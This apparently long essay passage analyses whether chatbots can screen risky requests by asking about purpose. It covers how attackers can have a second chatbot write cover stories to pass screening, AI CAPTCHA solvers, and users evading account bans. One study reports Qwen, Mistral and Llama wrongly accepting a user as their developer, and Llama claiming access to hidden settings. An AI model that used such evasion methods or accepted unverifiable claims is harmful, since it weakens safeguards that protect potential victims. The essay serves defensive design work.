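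A stalker with one victim may need only one answer, so they spend the full 30 minutes of effort on that answer. But many people can use the same story. If one stalker posts a working story online, the next hundred only have to type it in. Children already share ways to get around age checks as well.

Changing the questions often would help, since a prepared story might not cover them, and a stalker who improvises may contradict what they said earlier. But this also assumes that a person is improvising the answers.

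### When software does the work

An attacker can hand this work to a second chatbot, which can write a story about a suspicious ex-partner and answer each follow-up question in the voice of a frightened driver. Suppose this cuts the preparation from 30 minutes to 2 and the replies from 4 minutes to half a minute of copying and pasting. Over 30 requests, the attacker then spends 2/30 + 0.5 minutes, or about 34 seconds, on each. The honest user still spends 4 minutes, about seven times as long.

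Language models can easily write replies to follow-up questions. A language model wrote the users' messages in CarryOnBench, and human raters found most of a sample natural. An honest user could also have a chatbot write the replies, but then answering the questions would take no effort for anyone.

Websites have already tried something similar with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles in which visitors read warped letters or pick out traffic lights. In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) describes the premise as economic. The task should take a person little effort but be expensive to automate, so that registering accounts by the thousand would cost money.

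By 2023, CAPTCHAs generally took more effort for people than for bots. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of kinds found on popular websites, and compared their results with those of the best published attacks.

| Type of puzzle | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Software: seconds | Software: accuracy |
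|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick a box (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Pick the images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Pick the images (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

The software figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is indirect. For distorted text, the human accuracy figure is the share of puzzles on which people agreed with each other. Even so, the puzzles were about as hard for people as for software, and often harder.

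Attackers who couldn't automate a puzzle could pay people to solve it, through what Searles and colleagues call CAPTCHA farms. They could also pay people to answer a chatbot's questions. At the roughly $8 an hour that the researchers paid their participants, 4 minutes of replies would cost an attacker 53 cents. The disability applicants who gave up when offices closed implicitly valued their time at $100 an hour, so 4 minutes of hassle would cost them the equivalent of $6.67.

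Puzzle designers have since made puzzles that are hard for AI again, at least for a time. In *COGNITION* (2025), general-purpose AI models solved 42.3% of puzzles on the first try, and the strongest solved 50% to 60%. The models solved simple recognition puzzles reliably and cheaply but did badly on some other kinds. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents interactive puzzles built around such weaknesses. People solved 98.8% of them on the first try, while the best AI agent solved 5.9% and cost $3,122 to run over the test. A few months later, *HLL* (2026) found that several models copied text almost perfectly, but even the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, made mistakes when it had to click icons in order.

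In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted an account of a restricted Claude model that spent so long looking for the odd shape out that the puzzle expired (*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*). But *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026), published the same month, describes a solver whose costs follow the F/n + m pattern. According to the abstract, which Schneier quotes in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (2026), ordinary AI agents spend as much on the hundredth puzzle of a kind as on the first. The new solver uses a slow general model on unfamiliar puzzles and trains a fast detector on the answers. The detector usually learns a new kind after one or two encounters, and the whole system gets 85.4% right. The solver recovered every time in a simulated year when the website altered its images monthly to defeat the detector.

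Some CAPTCHAs still work because they require tasks that AI models do badly, such as spotting shapes and dragging pieces into place. A chatbot's follow-up questions require only a few plausible sentences, which language models write well, so the gap between human and model ability that *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* exploits is missing here.

Proof-of-work gives the puzzle to the computer instead of the person. Engineers proposed it to fight spam. Before sending an email, the sender's computer would have to solve a calculation that takes, say, 10 seconds. Someone who sends 30 emails a day would use 5 minutes of computer time and might never notice. A spammer who sends a million would need 10 million seconds, or about 116 days on one machine. But a spammer who controls 1,000 hijacked computers would finish in under 3 hours, and someone else would pay for the electricity. Making the calculation long enough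 to hinder that spammer would make email unusable for people with old computers. Proof-of-work is even less useful for screening requests for advice about trackers, because a stalker needs only one answer and would wait the same 10 seconds as everyone else.

### What questions cost honest users

Some honest users leave when a website makes them do something extra. Searles and colleagues measured this in a second study, in which some participants came to solve CAPTCHAs and others thought they were testing forms for creating accounts. Of the 574 people who started, 174 (30%) left before the end. Those filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who came to solve CAPTCHAs, and nearly half of the people who left the account forms did so before solving the first CAPTCHA. People seem to be more annoyed by a task that interrupts them than by the same task when they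 expect it, although the account forms were also more work.

If a chatbot's questions drove away 30% of honest users, 686 would remain. Giving the full answer to everyone who finished the questions would then be better than refusing everyone only if at most 6 of the 20 stalkers got through. Asking questions before giving out the guide to finding trackers is even harder to justify. The guide scores 637 when everyone gets it. Losing 30% of the drivers would cut its benefit from 837 to 586, so asking would lower the score even if it stopped every stalker.

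The 30% figure is a rough guide at best, because the participants were earning a dollar or two for ten puzzles in a row, and a frightened driver has much more at stake. Doubling the pay halved the share who abandoned the account forms, which suggests that people put up with more when they care more about the outcome. That would include determined stalkers.

Answering questions about purpose can also require disclosing private facts, which solving a CAPTCHA doesn't. To explain why they need the answer, a driver might have to describe an abusive relationship, where they park and whom they suspect, while a stalker can invent a story and reveal nothing. Some people won't type those details into a company's chatbot. For others it would be dangerous, since a partner who tracks their car may also read their phone and learn from the conversation what the driver knows.

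The questions would also be harder for some honest users than for others. In Searles and colleagues' study, solving times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for every year of age. The disability office closings most affected people with little education, and the older Pennsylvanians who enrolled in response to help were more often native English speakers than those who had enrolled without it. Someone writing in a second language might need 10 minutes for replies that take a fluent writer 4, and might still sound evasive, while a stalker using a chatbot would have replies in perfect English.

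Some people will feel that the chatbot is accusing them. The closest evidence is about refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 Americans a request to make to a chatbot, along with a harmless or harmful reason for it, and had them rate the reply. The reply could be a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons and a safer suggestion, a partial answer in general terms, or a full answer.

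The reason participants were assigned for asking made almost no difference to their ratings, which depended mainly on whether the reply gave them what they expected. Flat refusals lowered ratings the most. Partial answers lowered them less than half as much, even though they left out anything the user could act on. Each participant saw single replies that the researchers had prepared in advance, and played a role instead of asking for something they needed, so real users might react more strongly.

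The study didn't include a reply that asks the user a question, so we can only guess where one would rank. A question leaves open the chance of an answer, but it makes the user justify themselves. A long series of questions that ends in a refusal might well be worse than an immediate refusal. Honest users who object may also get less help, as users who protested did in CarryOnBench.

The ratings suggest that assistants should give something useful before asking questions. They don't show that every kind of partial answer works, because Zheng and colleagues describe theirs as deliberately vague, and vague answers aren't reliably safer than direct ones. A concrete answer to a safer question, like the guide to finding trackers, might also please users, but the study didn't test this.

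### Where effort still helps

A little effort can deter stalkers who barely want the answer, and a short follow-up question might stop a few whom the first question missed. With 9 stalkers in the 1,000, a follow-up that drives away 5% of the 991 honest users, about 50 people, is worthwhile if it stops one stalker. Three more follow-ups that each drive away about 50 more honest users would need to stop at least two stalkers in total, and the stalkers who remain by then are the patient ones. The Indonesian result is similar in that having to apply screened people, and the extra distance did not improve the screening.

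Follow-up questions can be a stronger deterrent to someone who needs many answers, each worth little. A fraudster might want a different message for each of 10,000 victims, with each message worth a minute's work. Four minutes of questions per message would take 667 hours, about 17 weeks of full-time work, and the fraud would no longer be worth it. An honest user who wants help with one message spends 4 minutes once. If the questions also depend on the particular message, so that no single story covers them all, the fraudster has to prepare a new story each time and spends 34 minutes per message instead of 4.

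This defence depends on a person writing the replies. If software writes them at one cent per set, the fraudster pays $100 for all 10,000 sets, and it no longer matters whether a story can be reused. Questions would then deter only people who don't think of using software, or for whom the assistant's answer is worth less than a cent.

A chatbot can at least spare most honest users the questions by asking about purpose only after many similar requests from the same account. A driver worried about a hidden tracker will rarely ask about trackers 20 times in a week. A fraudster will reach the limit quickly but can then open another account, so the price of an account becomes the deterrent instead of the questions.

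## Consistency checks and tests of knowledge

Follow-up questions can also expose an attacker, because a liar has to keep invented answers consistent. A stalker might claim to drive an electric car and later say they suspect the garage that changed its oil, a mistake an honest driver would rarely make.

Suppose a chatbot works ten checks like this into a conversation about trackers and refuses anyone who slips even once. In this invented example, honest users slip on 2% of the checks, through poor memory or hasty typing, and stalkers slip on 20%. Then 82% of honest users pass (0.98¹⁰), but only 11% of stalkers do (0.8¹⁰). The likelihood ratio for passing is 0.13, and giving the full answer to everyone who passes scores 586. But if stalkers slip on only 1% of the checks, 90% of them pass and the score is −1,008. Whether the checks work depends on how much more often real liars slip than honest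 people do.

### Hiding what counts as a good answer

*Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) models how well questions can sort people when nobody can verify the answers. An examiner wants to accept only people with certain profiles, where a profile is the set of facts about a person that matter to the examiner. The examiner asks yes-or-no questions and accepts a set of answers if and only if someone with an acceptable profile would give it honestly. Honest people with acceptable profiles therefore always pass.

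Liars don't know which sets of answers the examiner accepts, but they notice patterns in them. A liar's rank, d, is the number of answers they can combine to predict another one. A liar of rank 0 notices only that everyone who gets through says yes, or no, to a particular question. A liar of rank 1 also notices links between two answers, such as "anyone who says no to this says yes to that". The liar then picks at random from all the sets of answers that fit the patterns they have noticed, so

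chance of success = (sets of answers the examiner accepts) ÷ (sets of answers that fit the liar's patterns).

In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, the examiner is looking for scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. Asking about each field directly gives eight possible sets of answers, four of them acceptable. A liar of rank 0 sees no pattern in the acceptable sets, because no single answer is compulsory, and passes half the time by guessing. A liar of rank 1 notices that, in those sets, a no to one field always goes with a yes to the other two. Only the acceptable sets fit that pattern, so this liar always passes.

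Now suppose the examiner asks whether the scholar knows three particular books, one on law and economics, one on law and history, and one on economic history. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that scholars know a book if, and only if, they are interested in both of its fields. Someone interested in all three fields knows all three books, and someone interested in two fields knows one. The acceptable sets of answers are now three yeses or exactly one yes. The answer about one book never rules out either answer about another, so a liar of rank 1 sees no pattern and passes half the time.

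The examiner can do better still by adding four questions, each of which only one kind of acceptable scholar would answer yes. A liar of rank 1 who says yes to one of these can work out the other answers and pass. A liar who says no to all four sees no conflict between any two answers, so he may give any of the eight possible replies about the books, all of which fail. Twelve sets of answers fit the patterns this liar can see, and four of them are acceptable, so the chance of success is 1/3. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no questionnaire can do better against a liar of rank 1 when there are four acceptable profiles.

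If the tracker request worked like this, with every honest user passing and every stalker at rank 1, the scores would be:

| Questions | Stalkers who pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | All | −1,020 |
| About the three books | 1/2 | −20 |
| About the books, plus four more | 1/3 | 313 |

A liar of rank 2 always passes the book questions, because the answers about any two books determine the answer about the third. Glazer and Rubinstein prove two general results about using questions to detect liars who can reason about the answers.

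First, for any fixed d, the examiner can bring the liar's chance of passing towards zero as the number of acceptable profiles, n, grows. More profiles give the liar more ways to be right, but they also let the examiner ask many more questions without creating a pattern among any d + 1 of the answers. A liar of rank d then has to guess every answer. With L questions there are 2ᴸ possible sets of answers, and at most n are right, so the chance of passing is at most n/2ᴸ. With eight acceptable profiles and ten such questions, a liar of rank 1 passes at most 8 times in 1,024. The possible number of questions grows exponentially with n, so the chance falls extremely fast.

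The other result favours the liar. If the liar's rank d is at least n − 1, where n is the number of acceptable profiles, the liar can pass any questionnaire. At most n − 1 well-chosen questions are enough to distinguish the n profiles, so the answers to those questions determine all the rest, and a liar of that rank can detect all of these dependencies. With four kinds of acceptable scholar, for example, rank 3 is always enough.

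### Answering as someone else

The result that favours the examiner depends on liars being able to notice patterns but not copy anyone who passed. Glazer and Rubinstein compare this to sneaking into a party where the guests wear military uniforms. A gatecrasher may notice that everyone in white also wears a navy emblem, but can't reproduce every detail of any one guest's outfit. They also assume that liars think only about the answers, not about the kind of person who would give them. They acknowledge that a liar who could infer that kind of person from the answers could probably answer as if they were that person.

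A liar who guesses that the examiner likes people who combine law and economics can pretend to be one and work out what such a person would have read, without having to find any patterns. This used to take some knowledge of the field, but now the liar can ask a chatbot to answer as a law professor who works on economics. The chatbot can also use the earlier answers as context, which makes contradictions less likely.

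An earlier paper, *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012), covers examiners who announce their rules. It opens with a customer at a full bar, where the hostess explained that only people meeting a friend inside could come in. The customer claimed to have a friend inside, and admitted that without the explanation they wouldn't have known which lie to tell. In the model, liars start from the truth and change whatever the rules tell them to change. This leads some of them to an acceptable answer and others to a wrong one, so carefully worded rules can still sort people. But the model is meant for people with little time and no expert advice, such as a patient trying to persuade a doctor, whereas a stalker with a second chatbot has plenty of time and advice.

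Language models can sound natural when playing a role, as the simulated users in CarryOnBench did. But matching a hidden pattern is harder, so a well-designed questionnaire might still catch some stalkers who use a language model to answer it.

The tracker request is also difficult to screen because the assistant can hardly hide which purposes are acceptable, even if the stalker has no chatbot to help. A scholar may not guess that an examiner wants people with two interests out of three, but everyone knows that fear of being tracked is an acceptable reason and planning to follow an ex-partner isn't.

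Second, honest drivers lead very different lives. If the chatbot asks 20 yes-or-no questions about when the worry began, where the driver parks and who else has had the keys, there are about a million possible sets of answers, and nearly all of them could be true of some frightened driver. The chatbot can't reject these answers without rejecting honest people, so a stalker who answers at random will usually pass. Questions about books work because real scholars of the right kind would give only a few of the possible sets of answers.

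### Catching liars in conversation

Questions like these do catch liars, at least in some settings. *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) compared two ways of interviewing passengers in an airport trial. In the standard method, security agents asked everyone the same questions and watched for signs of nervousness. In the new method, agents chatted with passengers about themselves, then asked about something a person with that background ought to know. *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* (Bower) gives the example of someone who claims to have studied at Oxford. The agent might ask how to get from the train station to the university by public transport.

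The researchers trained 79 of 162 agents at major European airports to use the new method. They sent 204 volunteers through security with false backgrounds, about one for every 1,000 genuine passengers. The volunteers had a week to prepare, and their payment of about $95 doubled if they fooled the agent. Agents using the new method caught 66% of them, compared with less than 5% for the standard method. Under either method, agents flagged fewer than 1% of genuine passengers. Volunteers who tried several times did no better, according to Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014). Retrying may not help much when the questions change each time.

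If a chatbot did as well as these agents, 34% of stalkers would pass, along with at least 99% of honest users, and the score would be about 290. The agents' results are the best evidence that questions alone can separate honest people from deceptive ones. The conversation can also be pleasant. Dando and Ormerod (2020), in *Aviation security by consent*, surveyed 120 genuine passengers, half of whom had the conversation and half the other kind of interview. Those who had the conversation said about eight times as many words to the agent, enjoyed the experience more (4.5 out of 5, against 3.1) and were no less happy to share personal information.

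One reason for caution is that Ormerod and Dando market the method through a company. The psychologist Mark Frank also told Bower that the volunteers knew they were in no danger of arrest, so their behaviour may not resemble that of real attackers. A later experiment by one of the same researchers was much less encouraging.

In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) asked 60 students to collect boxes from a building across campus and another 60 to pretend that they had. Ten trained interviewers judged whether each student was telling the truth. They asked some students only questions that the students could expect, and asked others unexpected questions as well, either about how they had planned the task or about places and times, such as where the boxes stood in relation to the door. The table shows how many students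 the interviewers believed, with the airport trial for comparison. The last two columns show what would happen if the chatbot believed honest users as often as interviewers believed truth-tellers, and stalkers as often as interviewers believed liars.

| Questions | Truthful people believed | Liars believed | Likelihood ratio | Tracker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 75% | 80% | 1.07 | −865 |
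| Unexpected, about planning | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | −612 |
| Unexpected, about places and times | 75% | 45% | 0.60 | −165 |
| Airport conversation | over 99% | 34% | 0.34 | about 290 |

Interviewers were most accurate when they asked about places and times, but even then their overall accuracy of 65% was not significantly better than chance. Each figure in the first three rows comes from only 20 students, so the true rates could be quite different.

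Other experiments have used unexpected questions more successfully. Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed the members of pairs who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had, and the others were lying. Lying pairs contradicted each other more than truthful ones, but only on questions they hadn't expected, such as where they sat. Comparing the two accounts correctly identified up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers, especially when the interviewer asked for a drawing of the restaurant, according to the abstract quoted in *What's a good trick for outsmarting liars?* (2011). A chatbot usually talks with one person, so it has no second account to compare.

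Reviews of the research disagree about how much such techniques help. *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, which pooled studies of ways to make lying harder, reported that they classify 71% of statements correctly. Parkhouse and Ormerod put the figure for standard interviews at 56%, and also describe a challenge by Levine and colleagues. The 71% combines people's judgements, which were right 62% of the time, with statistical analysis of transcripts, which was right 78% of the time. Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) looked at people's judgements in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* Across 23 studies with nearly 3,000 participants, untrained observers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, as ZME Science's *How to spot a liar* reports.

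### Lies about plans

Most of this research is about the past, but a stated purpose is often about the future. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) studied lies about plans among 77 students at Maastricht University. About half planned to install a virus on a university computer, and the rest planned to install a program for making presentations. The virus group also prepared a cover story, which could involve the same presentation program. Before they could start, a researcher posing as an IT employee stopped them and asked what they intended to do. The researcher then asked less predictable questions, such as which part of the presentation was hardest to plan.

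The liars' answers were no less plausible than the truthful ones and, if anything, slightly more detailed. The unexpected questions didn't help tell them apart. Bogaard and colleagues point out that people describing a plan have no experience of the event to draw on, which may make the truth easier to imitate. They warn that immigration officers who ask travellers about the purpose of their trips may not be able to spot liars by a lack of detail. The study was small, and earlier experiments on lies about plans had mixed results, but it is closer to a purpose question than the lunch experiment is.

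This may also explain why the airport agents did so well. They were testing claims about a person's background, such as having studied at Oxford, and a real student would know many small facts about the place. "I think someone is tracking my car" is harder to test, because a frightened driver may know nothing about trackers, cars or the law, and may have no clear reason for the suspicion. A fleet manager's claim is easier to test because a real manager would know the details of the job.

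### In a chat window

The airport question about Oxford works because the passenger has to answer it on the spot. In a typed chat, the stalker can look up the bus route or ask another chatbot. Typed chat also removes some cues to lying and makes others harder to interpret. In *Detecting lies in investigative interviews*, Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024) had 30 people memorize a false identity and examined how quickly and accurately people answered unexpected questions about themselves. An assistant could measure delays too, but a slow reply might only mean that the user is typing on a phone or looking after a child. A stalker who pastes replies from a chatbot might be faster than an honest user.

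In typed chat, an assistant can compare every statement with all the earlier ones, so it might find contradictions that an interviewer would miss. Parkhouse and Ormerod found that people who read the transcripts afterwards judged answers to unexpected questions more accurately than answers to expected ones, although the interviewers had not benefited from asking unexpected questions. The stalker's chatbot might also find contradictions in its reply before sending it.

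None of the interview experiments gave liars software to help them prepare. Their results probably apply to a stalker who improvises, so consistency checks should stop some careless attackers. The results are a poor guide to a stalker who prepares with software, which also removes most of the preparation effort that makes a made-up story a burden.

Stalkers also have a stronger motive to seem credible than most volunteers in experiments. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021), a review of experiments, found that truthful people include more checkable details than liars. The difference was smaller when speakers had an incentive to seem credible, as anyone who wants an answer from a chatbot does.

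### Questions about who someone is

Companies have long used knowledge questions to check identity, such as asking for the name of a first pet before resetting a password, but impostors can guess the answers and real users can forget them. Google researchers estimated in 2015 that an attacker with a single guess would get an English speaker's favourite food right about one time in five, and found that 40% of the company's English-speaking American users couldn't recall their answers when they needed them. The American standards agency NIST does not accept answers to such questions as a secret for logging in.

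A person's relatives and former partners are the people best able to answer questions in that person's place. This is a particular problem with the tracker request, because a stalker may well be a relative or former partner.

A bank can check a customer's answer against its records, but an assistant that asks users to prove something about themselves usually has nothing to compare their replies with, and may accept them anyway. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (September 2026), Abbas and Xu told five assistants that the user had helped to develop them. All five replied that they couldn't confirm this. The researchers then asked each assistant to write ten questions that would distinguish one of its original developers from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers.

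Claude declined, saying it had no way to check the replies. ChatGPT asked questions but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity, and concluded that it couldn't verify the claim. Qwen and Mistral wrote technical questions, marked the answers themselves and declared the user verified, and Qwen welcomed the user back to the team. Llama also accepted the user as its developer, then claimed to see details of its own hidden settings, though the researchers had no evidence that it could.

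The user's answers came from public information about the models and general engineering knowledge. Some of Mistral's questions were about undisclosed data and private internal tools, so it couldn't have known whether the answers were right. It judged them by whether they sounded like a developer's, so they only had to be plausible, like a made-up story about a frightened driver. Abbas and Xu argue that harder questions wouldn't solve this, because leaked documents, a colleague or another model could supply the answers.

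Users didn't seem to gain anything from being accepted as verified. When asked, Qwen and Mistral both replied that verified users got neither more access nor looser safety rules, though these are only the models' own descriptions of what they would do. In a more direct test, Llama still refused requests for passwords to other services and the names of its servers. Judging by CarryOnBench, stating a false purpose may work better than claiming a false identity.

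Abbas and Xu tested only five models, with one claimed identity and one staged sequence of requests, so their experiment shows that this kind of mistake happens but not how often. Llama 3.2 is also much older than the best current models. The researchers worry most about software built on such models. If a program saves "verified developer" in a model's memory, later steps may treat it as a fact. They recommend that proof of identity come from outside the conversation, and that a model without such proof always answer that it can't verify the claim.

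### Competence and purpose

ChatGPT's distinction between knowledge and identity also applies to purpose. A quiz can show that someone understands vehicle wiring, but not whose vehicle they plan to wire.

Suppose the chatbot gives everyone the guide to finding trackers, but gives installation instructions only to people who can answer questions about running a fleet. The 50 managers gain at most 50 units in total. Each stalker who passes does 100 units of harm instead of 10, so even one would outweigh the managers' gains. The quiz would therefore have to stop all 20 stalkers, including any who work with vehicles and any who ask another chatbot for the answers.

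A technical quiz to decide who gets the full answer would be worse for honest users, because most of them are frightened drivers with no expertise. If 90% of the managers, 10% of the drivers and 40% of the stalkers pass, the chatbot answers 138 honest users and 8 stalkers, for a score of −662. Stalkers are then 2.8 times as likely as honest users to pass (the likelihood ratio).

In cybersecurity, too, a criminal hacker can pass any quiz that a professional penetration tester can pass. The quiz also turns away legitimate users, such as the owner of a small online shop who wants to understand how someone broke into it.

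The best argument for testing competence is that skilled attackers need less help, so the assistant adds less to the harm they do. If the eight stalkers who pass the quiz already know nearly everything in the answer, each might do only 10 extra units of harm, and the score would be 138 − 80 = 58. The quiz would keep out the beginners, whom the answer would help most.

This argument has two weaknesses. It applies equally to honest users, since those who pass already know much of the answer and gain less than 1 unit each, while those who most need help fail. It also assumes that beginners fail, but a stalker who knows nothing about cars can paste the quiz into another chatbot, pass, and get the full benefit of the answer. If the other 12 stalkers do this and each causes 100 units of harm, the score falls from 58 to −1,142.

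Testing competence makes more sense when the danger is that honest users will hurt themselves. Someone who wants to wire a tracker into their own car could cause a fire if they don't know what a fuse is for. The chatbot could ask what similar work they have done, and suggest a mechanic or a battery-powered device if they sound unsure. An honest user has little reason to overstate their experience, because a bad installation would put them at risk when they drive the car.

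## Penalties for lying and requests for proof

Nothing a user types in the chat, including quiz answers, can show whose car they mean to put a tracker in. A tax office has the same problem, because a taxpayer can write any figure on a return. The figure carries some weight because the office may later audit the return and fine the taxpayer. A chatbot's provider can sometimes do something similar with a stated purpose, since it holds the account, the conversation log and perhaps the user's real name.

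### What a lie has to cost

Let q be the chance that the provider catches a lie and can identify the liar, L what the liar then loses, and V what the answer is worth to them. The threat of a penalty deters the lie if

q × L > V.

Suppose a user can get an answer worth $100 by lying about their purpose. A stalker who opened a $20 account under a false name has a 10% chance of losing the account for lying. The expected loss is $2, so the stalker lies. A professional who signed up under their own name has only a 1% chance of being caught, but would lose $50,000 in fines and future work. The expected loss is $500, so the professional doesn't lie. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why identity matters more than detection. Even if the provider caught every lie, the stalker would lose only $20, which is less than the answer is worth.

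Suspending throwaway accounts in effect charges users for answers. If each request carries a 10% chance of suspension, an account lasts ten requests on average, and each answer costs about $2. To deter someone who values an answer at $100, the provider has to tie the account to something the user can't easily replace, such as a legal name or an employer. Some people will still lie, such as a ransomware gang that expects to earn $100,000 from an answer and would accept an expected loss of $500.

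*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists penalties as one of three sources of lying costs. The other two, the work of faking something and a dislike of lying, matter less for a stalker with a prepared story. The paper adds a lying cost to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. This cost grows with the size of the lie, and a number k scales the cost of every lie, so lying has no cost when k = 0.

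In the earlier example, a doctor's patients have pain from 0 to 10 and each want one unit more than the right dose. Suppose a patient's dislike of a dose grows with the square of its distance from the dose they want, and the penalty for exaggerating is k times the square of the exaggeration. In this model, every patient exaggerates by up to 1/k points. At k = 1, a patient whose pain is 5 says 6, and the doctor subtracts one and gives the right dose. The patient gains nothing by lying, but telling the truth would have led to too low a dose, because the doctor would still have subtracted one. At k = 4, the same patient says about 5¼.

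The doctor can't do this at the top of the scale. A patient at 9.8 has no room to exaggerate by a full point, so the patients in the worst pain all say 10. Kartik shows that some of this pooling remains however heavy the penalty for lying is, although it shrinks as k grows. For an assistant, this suggests that penalties alone will be least effective at telling apart users who make the claim that unlocks the most.

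### Checking only some claims

The alternative is to check what people say. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, assumed that a fact only one person knows stays private unless somebody pays to verify it. This assumption helps explain why ordinary debt is so common. The lender inspects the books only when a borrower says they can't pay, because that is the only claim that would save a dishonest borrower money, and so the only one worth paying to check.

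Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study how to award a prize that several claimants want, such as a job that a dean can give to one of several departments. Each department knows how well it would use the job. The dean can check a claim at a cost, for instance by asking for documents. In the best rule, the dean picks a favoured department and a threshold. The favoured department gets the job without any checks unless another department's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, is above the threshold. In that case, the dean checks the highest claim and awards that department the job if the claim is true. Exaggerating doesn't help, because any claim big enough to beat the favoured department leads to a check.

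In the model, checks never make mistakes and proof takes the claimant no effort. Neither is true of identity papers, but an assistant could still follow the same pattern by giving everyone the guide to finding trackers and asking for proof only from people who want installation instructions.

Whether the proof is worth collecting depends on how much better the restricted answer is. The 50 fleet managers already get 0.8 units each from the advice on company systems, so the full instructions add only 10 units in total. If collecting and checking documents takes 0.1 units per manager, the gain falls to 5. Each stalker who gets through with false papers does 90 more units of harm than with the guide, so to be worthwhile the check would have to stop all but about 3 stalkers in 1,000, which few document checks can do.

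Requiring proof is more useful when no safe version of the answer exists. Suppose 980 security testers and 20 criminals ask for a working attack on a piece of software, and anything less is useless to the testers. Helping a tester is again worth 1, and helping a criminal again does 100 in harm. If the checks take away 0.1 units per tester and let through 2% of the criminals, the score is 882 − 40 = 842. If a third of the testers can't provide proof that the company accepts, the score falls to 588 − 40 = 548.

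People can also fake the evidence a check relies on. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test in that case, using car emissions as an example. Suppose approval is worth 1 to a carmaker, faking each point of cleanliness costs 0.5, and cars above zero deserve approval. The regulator should then require a score of 2. Faking a pass for a car just below zero would cost slightly more than approval is worth, so its maker doesn't try. But the maker of a car at 0.5, which deserves approval, has to fake 1.5 points at a cost of 0.75. The strict standard keeps out all the bad cars, but makers of decent cars that score below 2 have to cheat to pass.

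Perez-Richet and Skreta find, as in their 2024 paper on scores, that easier faking makes even the best test less accurate. If faking takes no effort and carries no penalty, a test can be informative only if it can detect the faking. The same applies to a sentence typed into a chat.

Limited penalties lead to a similar compromise. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) studies how to award a prize when the penalty for winning with a false claim is limited. Someone who lies to an assistant from a throwaway account similarly risks losing only the account. With many claimants, the best rule shortlists everyone whose claim is above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks a winner at random from the shortlist. This gives people with weaker claims a chance of winning honestly, so they have less to gain from lying. An assistant can likewise give a curious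 person without credentials a reason to be honest, since a good general answer will often satisfy them, but it has nothing to offer a stalker in return for honesty.

### The stated purpose as a record

A provider can use a stated purpose long after the conversation ends. Suppose someone says that they manage a delivery fleet and gets the advice on company systems. Two weeks later, someone using the same account asks how to fit a tracker so that the driver won't notice it. A manager whose drivers had agreed to be tracked would have no reason to ask this.

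Comparing a user's stated purpose with their later requests raises the chance of catching a lie. If the provider also asks for documents, it is more likely to know who the liar is. Suspending the account ensures that a user caught lying loses at least that account, and limiting help to the stated purpose reduces what a user can gain by lying.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user whose other activity contradicted their stated purpose. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to source German magnetic sensors through a distributor in China, claiming that the customer wanted them for civilian biomedical work. On the same account, the manager wrote briefings for a director that described such purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane on its own. It banned the account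 and began monitoring for attempts to open new ones.

The record is a limited deterrent. It catches people only after they have their answer, so it works better against someone who needs fifty answers than against a stalker who needs one. The person stating the purpose may also not be the person who uses the answer. Anthropic found a reseller running one account for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

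Banning an account may not keep its owner out for long, either. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down the accounts of a platform that served virologists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform had also sent its traffic through a service that stores no conversations, so there was no record to check users' claims against.

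### Declarations to sellers

Other sellers have relied on declarations backed by penalties for much longer. Americans who buy a gun from a dealer fill in a federal form that asks whether they have a felony conviction and whether they are buying the gun for themselves. A knowingly false answer can bring up to ten years in prison. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that federal background checks had blocked about 112,000 purchases in the 2017 fiscal year. The firearms bureau sent about 12,700 of these cases to its field offices, and federal prosecutors had taken up 12 by June 2018.

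That is about one prosecution for every 9,300 blocked purchases. If a buyer would pay $500,000 to avoid prosecution, the expected loss from lying is about $54, less than most guns cost. Some of those buyers may have misunderstood the form or not known they were disqualified, so the prosecution rate for deliberate liars is probably somewhat higher. Prosecutors told the auditors that these cases take a lot of work and do less for public safety than cases involving gun violence. Since 2022, federal law has required the authorities to notify state or local police of a blocked purchase within 24 hours, which makes a visit from an officer more likely but doesn't oblige anyone to prosecute.

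The form still works for felony convictions because the dealer checks buyers against a database. These checks stopped 112,000 sales even though hardly anyone was punished. But no database shows whether a buyer with a clean record is buying for somebody else. Asking about that is much closer to asking users their purpose, and the threat of prosecution is almost the only thing discouraging a false answer.

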